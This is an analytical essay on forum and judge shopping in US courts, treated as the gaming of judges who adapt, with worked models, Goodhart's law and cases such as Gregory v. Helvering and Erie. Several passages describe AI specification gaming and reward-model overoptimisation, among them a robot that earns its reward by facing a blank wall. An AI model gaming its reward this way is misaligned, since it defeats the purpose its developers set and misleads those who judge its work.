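# Forum shopping and litigation strategy as gaming of judges and regulators who adapt

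## How litigants come to choose their judge, and what it means to game an evaluator

Forum shopping means choosing the court that seems most favourable from those that may hear a case. Judge shopping is forum shopping to get or avoid a particular judge. Litigants in the United States have long done both, mostly within the law.

Forum shopping is a topic in civil procedure, but it bears on a wider problem about rules. People can follow the letter of a fixed rule while defeating its purpose. A judge who reviews the conduct afterwards and reads the rule for its purpose can refuse to allow this, but that protection weakens if the people being judged have a say in who the judge will be. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related difficulty when they score one system's work with another system that has learned from human opinions, because the first system can drift towards whatever the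 second one overrates. An "evaluator" here is anyone or anything that judges conduct and rewards or penalises it, such as a judge, a regulator or a piece of software.

### Why several courts can hear one case

According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024), a court can decide a suit only if it has personal jurisdiction, which is authority over the parties, and subject matter jurisdiction, which is authority over the legal issues. Parties can consent to a court that lacks personal jurisdiction, but their consent cannot make up for a lack of subject matter jurisdiction.

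The United States has a federal court system and a separate system in each state. State courts can hear almost any kind of dispute. Federal courts hear a narrower range, mainly suits under the Constitution or federal law, suits involving the federal government, and larger disputes between citizens of different states. These ranges overlap, so a plaintiff can often file in either system.

Personal jurisdiction depends on the defendant's contacts with a state, and modest contacts can be enough. Kathy Keeton, who lived in New York, sued the Ohio company behind *Hustler* magazine for libel in New Hampshire. She had almost no connection with New Hampshire, but its six-year limit for libel suits made it the only state where her time to sue had not run out. The company sold some 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month there, and in *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court held that these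 regular sales gave the New Hampshire court jurisdiction.

Venue rules determine which of the courts with power over a case are proper places to bring it. The general federal statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Venue generally*, allows a suit in a district where any defendant resides, provided all the defendants reside in that state, or in one where a substantial part of the events took place. A suit over a nationwide product or government policy can meet that test in many districts. The Congressional Research Service notes that an association with members across the country may be able to sue wherever an affected member lives. Congress sometimes removes this choice, as it did when it sent certain challenges under the Clean Air Act to a single appeals court in Washington.

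Litigants can sometimes choose between courts in different countries. In July 1976 a small charter aircraft crashed in the Scottish Highlands and killed the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. A California court appointed Gaynell Reyno, a secretary to the lawyer who brought the case, to represent the passengers' estates, and she sued the American makers of the aircraft and its propeller in a California state court. She admitted that she did so because American law was more favourable to her claim. Scottish law did not recognise strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The manufacturers then tried to choose the court too. They moved the suit to a federal court in California, got it transferred to Pennsylvania, and there asked for dismissal in favour of Scotland under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a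 court decline a case which another court could hear far more conveniently.

The Pennsylvania judge agreed, an appeals court reversed him, and the U.S. Supreme Court restored his ruling in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). The Court reasoned that plaintiffs who can choose among several forums ordinarily pick the one whose law helps them most, so courts could hardly ever dismiss a case if a change to less favourable law weighed heavily against dismissal.

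### From the district to the judge

Choosing a court does not usually determine which judge will hear the case. The United States has 94 federal district courts, where trials take place, with more than 600 judges between them. Most of these courts assign new cases to judges at random. According to the Sixth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, clerks used to shuffle cards bearing the judges' names and draw the top one for each new case; software now makes the selection. The aim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Case Assignment and Numbering*, is that "the identity of the judge is not disclosed before the case is officially filed."

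Courts assign cases at random by custom, though, and no statute requires it. The relevant law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Division of business among district judges*, lets each court divide its work by its own rules and orders. Macfarlane (2024) states in *Constitutional Case Assignment* that litigants have no right to random assignment.

Some districts are so large that Congress has split them into divisions, each with its own courthouse. Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) describes the Northern District of Texas, whose seven divisions spare lawyers and parties a drive of up to six hours to Dallas. Many districts assign cases at random only among the judges of the division where the plaintiff filed, so a plaintiff can choose a judge by filing in a division that has only one.

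An administrative order can let litigants choose their judge, as happened in Amarillo. Matthew Kacsmaryk has been the only resident federal judge in the Amarillo division since 2019. In July of that year, the district's chief judge assigned him every case filed there except five per cent of the civil cases, which could go by lot to her. Her successor removed the exception in September 2022. Two months later, a group of physicians opposed to abortion filed a challenge there to federal rules on abortion drugs, knowing that Kacsmaryk would hear it.

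In *18. The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck counted 27 divisions in Texas. Eight of them, including Amarillo and Waco, sent every new civil case to one judge when he wrote. Plaintiffs filed a quarter of the country's patent suits in Waco in 2021. Vladeck has told CBS News that he regards forum shopping as inevitable, and judge shopping as somewhat different because the litigants know exactly which judge they will get.

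### What a judge controls before any verdict

Litigants care which judge hears their case because judges can decide cases of equal merit differently. A judge's lean is how far that judge's decisions in such cases depart, on average, from those of other judges. Lean can affect the final ruling, but much of its effect can come earlier in the case.

The federal rule on pretrial management, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Rule 16*, lets a judge summon the lawyers to take early and continuing control of the case. The judge then sets deadlines in a scheduling order, and individual judges add standing orders. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024), in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, point out that these practices affect the speed, order and cost of each stage, and so may affect the result.

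A judge can also stay a suit, or pause it while something else happens. In *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court treated this as part of every court's power over its own docket, though the party who wants the stay must make a strong case for it. The judge whom the plaintiff picked also rules on the defendant's request to transfer the suit to another court.

The judge then rules on substance, and can dismiss a claim that has no basis in law, exclude an expert's evidence, or grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. In patent suits the judge also defines the contested terms of the patent, and the jury must use those definitions.

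Appeal courts can correct errors, but they give trial judges considerable discretion over case management. In *Piper*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that appeal courts should reverse a ruling on *forum non conveniens* only for a clear abuse of discretion.

### One lawsuit from filing to judgment

An invented case shows the choices open to a litigant. A grain dryer catches fire on a farm and destroys the barn. The farmer wants $2 million from the manufacturer, whose factory and head office are in another state.

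1. The farmer's lawyer chooses the court. She could sue in state or federal court, at home or in the manufacturer's state. She compares time limits, the law on defective products and the likely juries, and settles on the federal court at home.
2. She chooses the division. Two of the district's three divisions draw lots among several judges. The third has a single judge with a name for early trial dates, and the local rules let her file there.
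3. She chooses the claim. The same fire can support a claim of carelessness, of strict liability or of broken warranty, and she leads with the theory that this judge has received well before.
4. The manufacturer responds. Had the farmer sued in her own state's court, it could have moved the case to federal court. As things stand, it asks for a transfer to the district where its engineers work, and failing that for a stay until a similar suit there has finished. The judge refuses both.
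5. The judge sets a trial date twelve months away, admits the farmer's expert and denies summary judgment. The dispute over the wiring will go to a jury.
6. The two sides decide whether to settle. If they do not, the jury gives its verdict, the judge enters judgment, and the loser may appeal.

The judge has influenced the price of a settlement by step 6, whatever a jury might have said. Ganglmair and colleagues set out a model of bargaining in patent suits, and its core fits the barn as well. Let ω be the farmer's chance of winning, W the award, and cP and cD what a trial would cost the plaintiff and the defendant. She will accept nothing below ωW − cP, which is what she expects to net from a trial. The manufacturer will pay up to ωW + cD, its expected loss. If each side is equally likely to be the one that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the expected settlement lies halfway between:

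S = ωW + (cD − cP)/2

The formula holds as long as her threat to go to trial is credible, which means that ωW is at least cP. (The patent version has a further term for the risk that the plaintiff loses the patent.) If the farmer has an even chance of winning $2 million, and costs are $200,000 for her and $400,000 for the manufacturer, the expected settlement is $1.1 million. If the tight schedule and the refusal to transfer raise the manufacturer's costs to $600,000 and leave hers unchanged, the expected settlement rises to $1.2 million, even though her case is no stronger.

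### Specification gaming and learned evaluators

In machine learning, specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. It is easiest to see with a fixed reward function, a formula that scores what a system did. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a point for each minute in which its camera shows no dirt. The robot can then earn every point by staying parked in front of a blank wall, because the score depends on the camera images and not on whether the floor is clean.

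Many things people want from an AI system are hard to capture in a formula of this kind. For example, nobody has a rule that measures whether an answer to a medical question is helpful. Developers therefore collect human judgements, for instance by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts such judgements and scores answers no person has looked at.

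Training then repeats a loop many thousands of times. The system being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an estimate with errors, so the loop also reinforces answers that score well only because of those errors. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This is called overoptimisation, and researchers have fitted scaling laws to how it progresses.

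This can happen without the policy intending to cheat, whereas the farmer's lawyer knew what she was doing in step 2. The evaluators also differ. An adaptive evaluator, such as a judge, can interpret a rule after the conduct and change its response when it sees the rule exploited. A reward model does something like interpretation when it scores cases that its training examples never covered, but in the basic loop it stays fixed until its developers retrain it.

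### Three routes to a favourable evaluator

Courts have often dealt with people who follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, and they can respond by interpreting the rule according to its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), for example, the Supreme Court refused a tax advantage to a transaction that fit the words of the statute but had no business purpose. The comparison between courts and AI training depends on whether this remedy ends gaming or leads litigants to game the judge instead of the rule.

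Someone who wants an undeserved reward from an adaptive evaluator can choose the evaluator, shape what it sees, or change its standards. The farmer's lawyer chose her evaluator when she filed in the division with a single judge, and a bank does the same when it arranges its business to fall under a milder regulator. The lawyer also shaped what the judge saw by leading with the theory her judge liked, although the facts of the fire were the same under any theory. A single plaintiff can seldom move an evaluator's standards towards the people it judges, but a steady flow of plaintiffs might, if a court that wants their cases adopts practices to attract them.

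Forum shopping means choosing the evaluator. Overoptimisation of a reward model mainly means shaping what the evaluator sees, because the policy ordinarily can't choose which reward model scores it and gains by producing outputs that the model scores too highly. The two need different remedies. Assigning judges by lot makes it hard to choose one, but a lawyer can still redraft the complaint once she knows which judge she has drawn. A more perceptive judge is harder to mislead, but a plaintiff who can file elsewhere can avoid that judge.

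## The view that gaming only moves from the rule to the judge

According to this view, judges who read a rule for its purpose only lead people who want to exploit its gaps to look for a judge who will allow it.

The full thesis combines the sociology of litigation, above all Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), with a group of papers on what happens to a measure when people select on it or try to exploit it. Neither literature contains the whole argument, and readers have to supply some arithmetic to connect the two.

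### Litigants who play for the rule

Galanter, a law professor, placed litigants on a continuum by how often they go to court. One-shotters, such as a spouse seeking a divorce or the victim of a car accident, are at one end. Repeat players, such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, are at the other. They fight many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. The farmer with the burnt barn is a one-shotter, while the dryer manufacturer's insurer may handle dozens of such fires.

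The farmer wants money and has no reason to care how her suit affects the law on grain dryers. The insurer also cares about the law, because a ruling today affects what it pays on every later claim. It can settle with a farmer whose facts would probably lead a court to make a rule that hurts insurers, and go to judgment against one who ignored the warning label. Settlements ordinarily set no precedent, so Galanter expected precedent to favor repeat players. This can happen without any judge being biased.

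His most detailed example came from Stewart Macaulay's study of American carmakers, whose dealers sued them under the Good Faith Act. A carmaker could sensibly spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its conduct towards every other dealer. It could also settle the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fight the rest. Macaulay concluded that, overall, this produced a series of cases favourable to the manufacturers.

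Another of Galanter's examples is weaker than it looks. The federal government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. It won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, but appellants of every kind won about two-thirds, so the government did only slightly better despite being more selective. Its selectivity may have helped it obtain favourable rules, which are harder to count.

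Case selection matters because evaluators adapt to the cases they receive. A judge can't close a gap in the law until somebody brings a suit that exposes it, so a litigant who controls which suits reach judgment has some control over what judges learn. Galanter, quoting a fellow scholar, added that high-volume litigants can obtain "the most favorable forum" and stress different issues in different courts.

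Galanter also discussed how conduct can reappear after a rule changes. He quoted a lawyer for the poor who questioned the value of winning a test case against a welfare rule, because the agency could replace the rule with a slightly different one that had the same aim. When American film censorship rules became more liberal, many censorship boards closed, and their contest with distributors gave way to what he called "a new and rougher game" between cinemas and coalitions of local officials and private groups. The censorship example shows that displacement happens, but without totals we can't tell whether as much censorship survived as before.

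Galanter called his essay speculative and allowed for exceptions. Rules can develop in favour of one-shotters, since judges also draw on a legal tradition that the parties don't control. Repeat players can also depart from their own best strategy, as when an insurer's staff litigate a large claim because settling it would put their careers at risk. He also expected that courts which investigated for themselves and checked compliance would reduce the advantages of the better-equipped side. If so, a more active evaluator reduces the total amount of gaming rather than just moving it. He doubted that such courts would last in the United States, where he thought active institutions tended to become passive over time.

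*A Classic at 25*, a later reassessment, raises a different objection, that success in court has little to do with why the powerful do well in social life. That may be right, but it concerns how much court victories matter, and case selection could work as described either way.

### Noise and adversaries

The carmakers acted on purpose, but a measure can also mislead people when nobody is trying to corrupt it, and the two cases call for different reforms. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

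Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure also selects for noise. If the measure equals the true goal plus random error, the options that score highest tend to have both a high true value and an error in their favor, so they turn out worse than they looked. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a gauge misreads winds stronger than its design allows. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may be legend, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people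 began to breed them.

Judge shopping mixes the regressional and adversarial kinds of Goodhart's law. A ruling can be seen as a measure of a claim's merit, with the judge's lean as the error in that measure. A plaintiff who picks the most favourable judge is selecting on error, and this is also adversarial because she does it deliberately while the courts would prefer their rulings to track merit. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, an agent who responds to an incentive can make the regressional effect worse just by selecting harder, without changing how the measure works. They distinguish this from finding a neglected cause of the measure and altering it, as the cobra breeders did. A lawyer who rewrites a complaint to suit a particular judge is closer to the breeders.

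When a remedy reduces noise, the noise stays reduced. If an appeal court halves the differences between trial judges, for example, the error that a plaintiff can select by choosing a judge also halves. But an adversary responds to a remedy by looking for something else to exploit. Only adversarial behaviour could therefore support a claim that gaming always returns in full, and settings without a capable adversary are poor tests of that claim. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for instance, did not capture adversarial effects because the models were too weak to manipulate the score.

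### What the best of several judges is worth

We can use a simple model to estimate the value of choosing a judge. Let m be the merit of a case, measured as its value before a judge of average lean. Judge j adds a lean b_j, so the case is worth m + b_j in that judge's court. Suppose that leans are normally distributed across judges, with mean zero and standard deviation s.

If a clerk draws the judge by lot, the leans cancel out on average and the plaintiff can expect m. If she knows every lean and may choose any of n judges, she takes the one with the largest, and can expect

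m + s·E(n)

where E(n) is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The case of two judges can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two leans is zero in expectation, and the gap between two standard normal draws averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, so E(2) ≈ 0.56. Numerical integration gives 1.16 for five judges, 1.63 for twelve and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few judges matter most, since moving from one judge to five adds more than moving from twelve to a hundred.

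The expected settlement in the burnt-barn case was $1.1 million before the judge's tight schedule raised the manufacturer's costs. If m is that amount and s is an invented $100,000, the farmer would get about $1,156,000 from the better of two judges, $1,216,000 from the best of five and $1,263,000 from the best of twelve.

All of the increase comes from the judge's lean. The farmer's case has the same merit in every court, so choosing among courts adds only error, whereas a coach who selects tall players also gets some real ability, because height and ability are correlated. Being able to choose a court can also lead people to file claims they otherwise wouldn't. A claim that would yield $100,000 before an average judge is not worth filing if legal costs are $200,000. Before the most favorable of twelve judges it would yield $263,000, and a lawyer might well take it.

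The model lets only the plaintiff choose the forum, but defendants can ask for a transfer. Assigning cases by lottery also removes the plaintiff's gain, as long as she gets only one draw.

### How much the shopper has to know

A lawyer can only estimate a judge's lean from past rulings, which also depended on the facts, the other lawyers and luck. Suppose her estimate for each judge equals the true lean plus an independent normal error with standard deviation t. The judge who looks most favourable probably looks that way partly because of error. This is regressional Goodhart again, but here it hurts the shopper, who tends to get a less favourable judge than she expected.

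Demski and Garrabrant describe the standard correction, a Bayes estimate, which pulls each noisy score back towards the typical value. In this model the lawyer multiplies each estimated lean by s²/(s² + t²). Her raw estimates have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), so the highest of n averages √(s² + t²)·E(n). Multiplying the two gives her real expected gain:

gain = r·s·E(n), with r = s/√(s² + t²)

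Here r is the correlation between estimated and true leans. It equals 1 when she knows the leans perfectly and approaches 0 when her information is worthless, in which case choosing a judge is no better than picking one at random. The correction keeps her from expecting too much, but it doesn't improve her information. With twelve judges, s at $100,000 and t equal to s, the best-looking judge seems to lean her way by about $230,000 but actually leans her way by about $115,000.

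More rulings give a better estimate of a judge's lean. If a single ruling varies by $300,000 for reasons unrelated to that lean, an average over k rulings has an error of $300,000/√k. The expected gains are then as follows:

| Judges to choose from | 1 past ruling each | 9 past rulings each | 81 past rulings each | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $18,000 | $40,000 | $54,000 | $56,000 |
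| 5 | $37,000 | $82,000 | $110,000 | $116,000 |
| 12 | $52,000 | $115,000 | $155,000 | $163,000 |

A lawyer who knows nine past rulings by each of five judges does better than one who can choose among twelve judges but knows only one ruling by each. This gives Galanter's repeat players a second advantage. An insurer that has appeared before the same judges for years already has a record of their rulings, while the farmer would have to hire a specialist who has one.

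Assuming a normal distribution is convenient, but it may understate the value of one extreme judge. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a measure of the same form, a goal plus an error. They proved that the effect of selection depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure stops tracking the goal only very slowly. If they follow a power law, which makes extremes much more frequent, pushing the measure higher can lower the goal.

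Something similar could happen on a bench of twelve. Suppose that eleven judges share the same slight lean against plaintiffs, one leans strongly towards them, and the standard deviation across all twelve is still s. That one judge then leans towards plaintiffs by 3.3s, twice the 1.63s that the normal model gives for the most favourable of twelve judges. A plaintiff also needs far fewer past rulings to spot such a judge.

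A judge's lean may also vary with the merit of the claim. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a case in which the measure's largest errors occur where the goal's true value is lowest, so that selecting on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. A judge who leaned furthest towards plaintiffs with the weakest claims would have a comparable effect, because the plaintiffs with the most to gain from filing in that court would be the ones who ought to lose.

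### When discretion helps the shopper

So far nothing in the model blames discretion. Judges differ under rigid rules too, because they find facts and manage trials differently. Let s₀ be the spread between judges under a fixed rule, and s₁ the spread once they may read the rule for its purpose. If plaintiffs can predict judges equally well in both conditions, discretion changes the gain from shopping by

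r·(s₁ − s₀)·E(n)

If every judge agrees that a tax shelter has no business purpose and refuses the deduction, the spread among judges' rulings does not grow. The taxpayer loses the loophole and gains nothing by filing elsewhere. Discretion can even narrow the spread, because a rigid rule may depend on a technical detail that judges classify inconsistently, although they would all agree on the rule's purpose.

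Discretion helps the shopper when judges disagree about a statute's purpose. A statute written as a compromise may have two conflicting aims, and judges who prioritize different aims will differ more in their rulings than judges who only have to count the days before a deadline. These differences may also grow if some courts change their practices to attract plaintiffs, which the model leaves out because it holds each judge's lean fixed.

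The thesis therefore holds only if discretion makes judges differ more from one another, in ways that plaintiffs can predict. It is not enough that judges have discretion and that plaintiffs shop among them.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that gaming only moves may mean that some of it moves or that all of it does. Suppose that a loophole is worth g to an exploiter under the literal rule, and that a judge of average lean, reading for purpose, leaves her with a. Purposive reading has taken away g − a. The share that she recovers by choosing her judge is

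D = r·(s₁ − s₀)·E(n) / (g − a)

The weak claim is that D is greater than zero. The strong claim is that total gaming is unchanged, so D equals 1 once the numerator also includes whatever she recovers by other means, such as rewording her claim or moving under a milder regulator.

Suppose a loophole is worth $300,000 under the literal rule, and all judges agree on that. Under discretion, the average judge cuts it to $50,000, with a spread of $100,000 across judges, so the exploiter has $250,000 to recover. If she can choose among twelve judges and knows nine past rulings by each, she recovers about $115,000, or 46 per cent. To recover everything through the choice of judge alone, she would need perfect knowledge of about a hundred judges, or one extreme judge of the kind described above.

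The weak claim requires only that discretion widen the differences between judges somewhat, and that plaintiffs know something about those differences and have some choice of judge. The strong claim lacks such general support, because the amount of gaming that purposive reading blocks depends on how well the average judge understands the rule, while the amount that shopping recovers depends on how far judges disagree. The two amounts can be equal, but the model doesn't require them to be.

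An exploiter who loses a loophole and has to use another route will usually keep less, because she presumably chose the loophole for being cheaper or more profitable than the alternatives. The best argument for the strong claim is that exploiters are adversaries who will try one route after another, as well-funded litigants do. But the claim holds only where the alternatives are nearly as good as what she lost, or where a change in the rules creates a new opportunity.

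The two claims also need different evidence. To test the weak claim, a researcher can check whether a reform that blocked one kind of gaming made another kind grow more than it otherwise would have. This requires a comparison group, such as similar cases the reform did not affect, and some reason to think that the plaintiffs who switched courts were forum shopping. A plaintiff who files at home after losing access to a distant court has also switched courts, which may be what the reformers wanted.

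Establishing the strong claim requires comparing, in a common unit, what exploiters gained before the reform with what they gained afterwards by every route. Counts of lawsuits can overstate how much of the gain survives. In the model with twelve judges and perfect knowledge, closing the most favourable court sends every shopper to the second most favourable, but the expected gain falls by nearly a third, from 1.63s to 1.12s. Counts can also understate the surviving gain, because they miss threatened suits that settle before anyone files and claims that lawyers have reworded to look like something else.

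Such hidden routes make the strong claim hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that gaming which seems to have stopped has moved somewhere nobody has looked. To make the claim testable, they would have to list the routes in advance. A lasting fall in total gaming across those routes would then count against the claim, even if many plaintiffs had moved to another court.

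## The view that courts learn and close the gaps

People who expect gaming to fall overall argue that courts learn from the exploits they see. A gap in a fixed rule stays open until the legislature amends the rule, but if one court refuses an exploit and other courts follow its ruling, the exploit may work once or not at all. Litigants may still shop for a judge, but on this view they gain less from doing so than they lose when courts close the gaps.

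Courts have several tools for this, and most of them make the law harder to predict.

### Reading a transaction by its substance

The standard American example is the tax case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The Revenue Act of 1928 did not tax shareholders on stock they received under a plan of "reorganization", and its definition of that word included a transfer of assets to a company that the same owners controlled. She proceeded as follows:

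1. On 18 September 1928 she had a new company, the Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she had Averill dissolved and received its only assets, the Monitor shares.
4. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45, and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

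Gregory's lawyers argued that she had met every element of the definition. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid her the sale proceeds as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with her. A federal appeals court then sided with the Commissioner, and so did the Supreme Court in January 1935, more than six years after the sale.

The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and it set her motive aside. It asked whether what she did was "the thing which the statute intended." The statute dealt with plans to reorganize a business, and Averill never had any business. It existed for six days to pass on some shares. The decision therefore interprets the word "reorganization", which is narrower than asserting a general power to penalize tax avoidance.

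The drawback is that taxpayers can no longer rely on the words of a statute alone. After *Gregory*, a company that lasts six days and does nothing is plainly not enough, but a planner might wonder whether one that lasts six months and makes a few trades would be.

### Standards and general anti-abuse rules

*Gregory* turned a precise definition into something closer to a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers set it in advance, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether the driver met it. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply.

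A simple version of this comparison shows why standards suit new exploits. Suppose that a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and that the standard costs A more each time someone needs advice and J more each time a court applies it. If n people seek advice and m cases go to trial each year, the rule pays for itself after

F / (nA + mJ) years

Let F be $2 million, A $500 and J $20,000. If 1,000 people seek advice and ten cases go to trial each year, the rule pays for itself in about three years. If only five people use a scheme each year and one of them goes to trial, the rule takes about 89 years to recover its cost. A new scheme usually has few users, and lawmakers may not have thought of it, so leaving it to a court makes sense.

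A general anti-abuse rule is, despite its name, a standard that lawmakers add to detailed rules. It lets the authorities disregard a transaction that fits those rules but defeats their purpose. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the law professor David Weisbach argued that such standards can keep the rest of the tax code simpler. Without them, drafters have to write provisions for rare transactions, because taxpayers will seek out any that the rules treat too generously.

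Judges developed an anti-abuse standard called the economic substance doctrine, which Congress later wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code as part of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. A transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than tax. When repeal of the Affordable Care Act seemed possible, Surly Subgroup's *The Status of Judicial Anti-Abuse Doctrines if Code Section 7701(o) Were Repealed* (2017) argued that the judge-made doctrine would survive. If so, courts can keep applying what they have learned even after the legislature repeals its own version.

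A standard can also deter schemes that never reach a court. Suppose that a scheme saves $300,000 in tax and costs $50,000 to set up, and that a taxpayer who loses in court must repay the tax with a $60,000 penalty. If x is the chance that the authorities notice the scheme and a court strikes it down, the scheme is worth trying as long as

300,000 − 360,000x > 50,000

which means as long as x is below about 69 per cent. Without the penalty the threshold is 83 per cent. A vague standard therefore deters few people unless the authorities audit often and penalties are substantial.

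Honest taxpayers bear some of the cost. A company with a genuine business reason for its reorganization also stands to lose $360,000 if a judge misreads the plan. Even a 10 per cent risk of that is an expected loss of $36,000, so the company may give up a sensible plan. The company also can't use the doctrine in its own favour, because taxpayers are normally held to the form they chose for a transaction, while the tax authority may look past it.

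Scholars disagree about how uncertain these doctrines are in practice. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, criticizes the traditional tests for weighing the facts of a case while ignoring the tax statute at issue. He writes that some judges consider the statute anyway, which creates inconsistency and confusion. The law review article *Corporate Shams*, by contrast, argues that more than a century of opinions together indicate where legal planning turns into abuse. Both could be right, since outcomes may follow a pattern across hundreds of cases even though individual judges differ. Those differences give people a reason to shop for a forum. An American taxpayer can usually contest a bill in the Tax Court before paying it, or pay first and sue for a refund in a district court or the Court of Federal Claims.

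*Corporate Shams* also points out that lawyers on both sides can use its findings. A planner who has read the opinions knows which features led judges to strike down earlier schemes and can leave those features out of the next one.

### Appeal, precedent and dismissal

Appeals narrow the differences between judges, but only after a long period in which nobody knows the answer, as Gregory found. Higher courts can also restrict the choice of court, as they did in patent cases through the *TC Heartland* ruling and orders to transfer suits out of Texas.

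Once a higher court has refused an exploit, precedent requires the courts beneath it to refuse it too, and lawyers stop recommending it. This makes the law more certain over time, and a standard that courts have applied often enough starts to work like a rule. But precedent also preserves mistakes, because judges hesitate to overturn a decision that people have relied on for decades.

Courts can deal with forum shopping directly by dismissing a case in favour of a better-placed court. Justice Robert Jackson gave some of the reasons for doing so in a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Ferens v. John Deere Co* (1990). Cases pile up in popular courts, jurors have to hear disputes unconnected to their community, and judges have to work out another place's law. Dismissal can deprive a plaintiff of the law she was shopping for, as it did when the *Piper* case went to Scotland. A plaintiff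 who files in a proper court can't be sure that the court will keep her case, though Jackson expected judges to use the doctrine only in "rather rare cases."

### How a Kentucky taxi company became a Tennessee one

A line of cases from 1928 to 1990 provides a longer test of how well courts correct an exploit. It began with a dispute over taxi service at the railway station in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Kentucky's courts refused to enforce contracts that gave one taxi company exclusive rights at a station, but federal courts enforced them. Under *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), a federal court hearing a dispute between citizens of different states could follow its own view of judge-made common law on questions it regarded as general.

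The Brown and Yellow taxi company had a contract of this kind with the Louisville & Nashville Railroad. Its owners wanted a federal court to rule on their exclusive rights, but the company, the railroad and their local competitor, Black and White, were all Kentucky corporations. In September 1925 the owners set up a Tennessee corporation with the same name, transferred the business to it and dissolved the old company, but the taxis stayed in Bowling Green. The new company signed a contract with the railroad on 1 December (Judge Knappen, 1926, *Black & White Taxicab & Transfer Co. v. Brown & Yellow Taxicab*) and sued its competitor about two months later.

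The Tennessee company won in April 1928, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped Black and White from interfering with the contract. The justices knew why the company had been created, but the transfer of the business was "actual, not feigned", and they declined to inquire into motives.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Gregory* less than seven years later, although in both cases the owners had set up a valid new company purely for a legal advantage. The difference is that the Tennessee company went on running taxis, while Averill did no business. Judging a transaction by its substance works best against shell companies, because someone willing to move a real business can often pass the test. The courts could stop the taxi company's manoeuvre only by removing the legal advantage it offered.

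They did so ten years later, in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). A passing train had injured Harry Tompkins as he walked beside the tracks in Pennsylvania, and he sued the railroad in a federal court in New York, where the company was incorporated. The railroad argued that Pennsylvania's courts would treat him as a trespasser and require it to take very little care for his safety. The lower federal courts considered Pennsylvania's rule irrelevant, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Swift* and held that federal courts must follow state law on such questions, including the decisions of state judges. Justice Louis Brandeis cited the taxi company's reincorporation as an example of what had gone wrong under *Swift*.

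After *Erie*, a federal court in Kentucky would have had to follow the Kentucky decisions against exclusive station contracts, so the move to Tennessee would have gained the owners nothing on that point. *Erie* closed this exploit almost completely, but it came ten years after the taxi ruling and 96 years after *Swift*. Justice Pierce Butler noted in dissent that nobody seemed to have questioned *Swift* for its first 50 years. Brandeis himself wrote that the Court would not have abandoned such an old doctrine if the only issue had been how to read a statute.

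The next correction came only three years later. Courts use choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law governs a dispute with links to several states, and *Erie* had left open whether federal courts could use their own. In *Klaxon Company v. Stentor Electric Manufacturing Co* (1941), a New York company had won $100,000 from a Delaware company in a Delaware federal court. It also wanted six per cent interest from 1929 under a New York statute, which came to about $60,000 by the 1939 verdict. The lower courts had allowed the interest without checking what Delaware's courts would do. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had to apply Delaware's choice-of-law rules, because otherwise a plaintiff could still get different law by filing in the federal court instead of the state court nearby.

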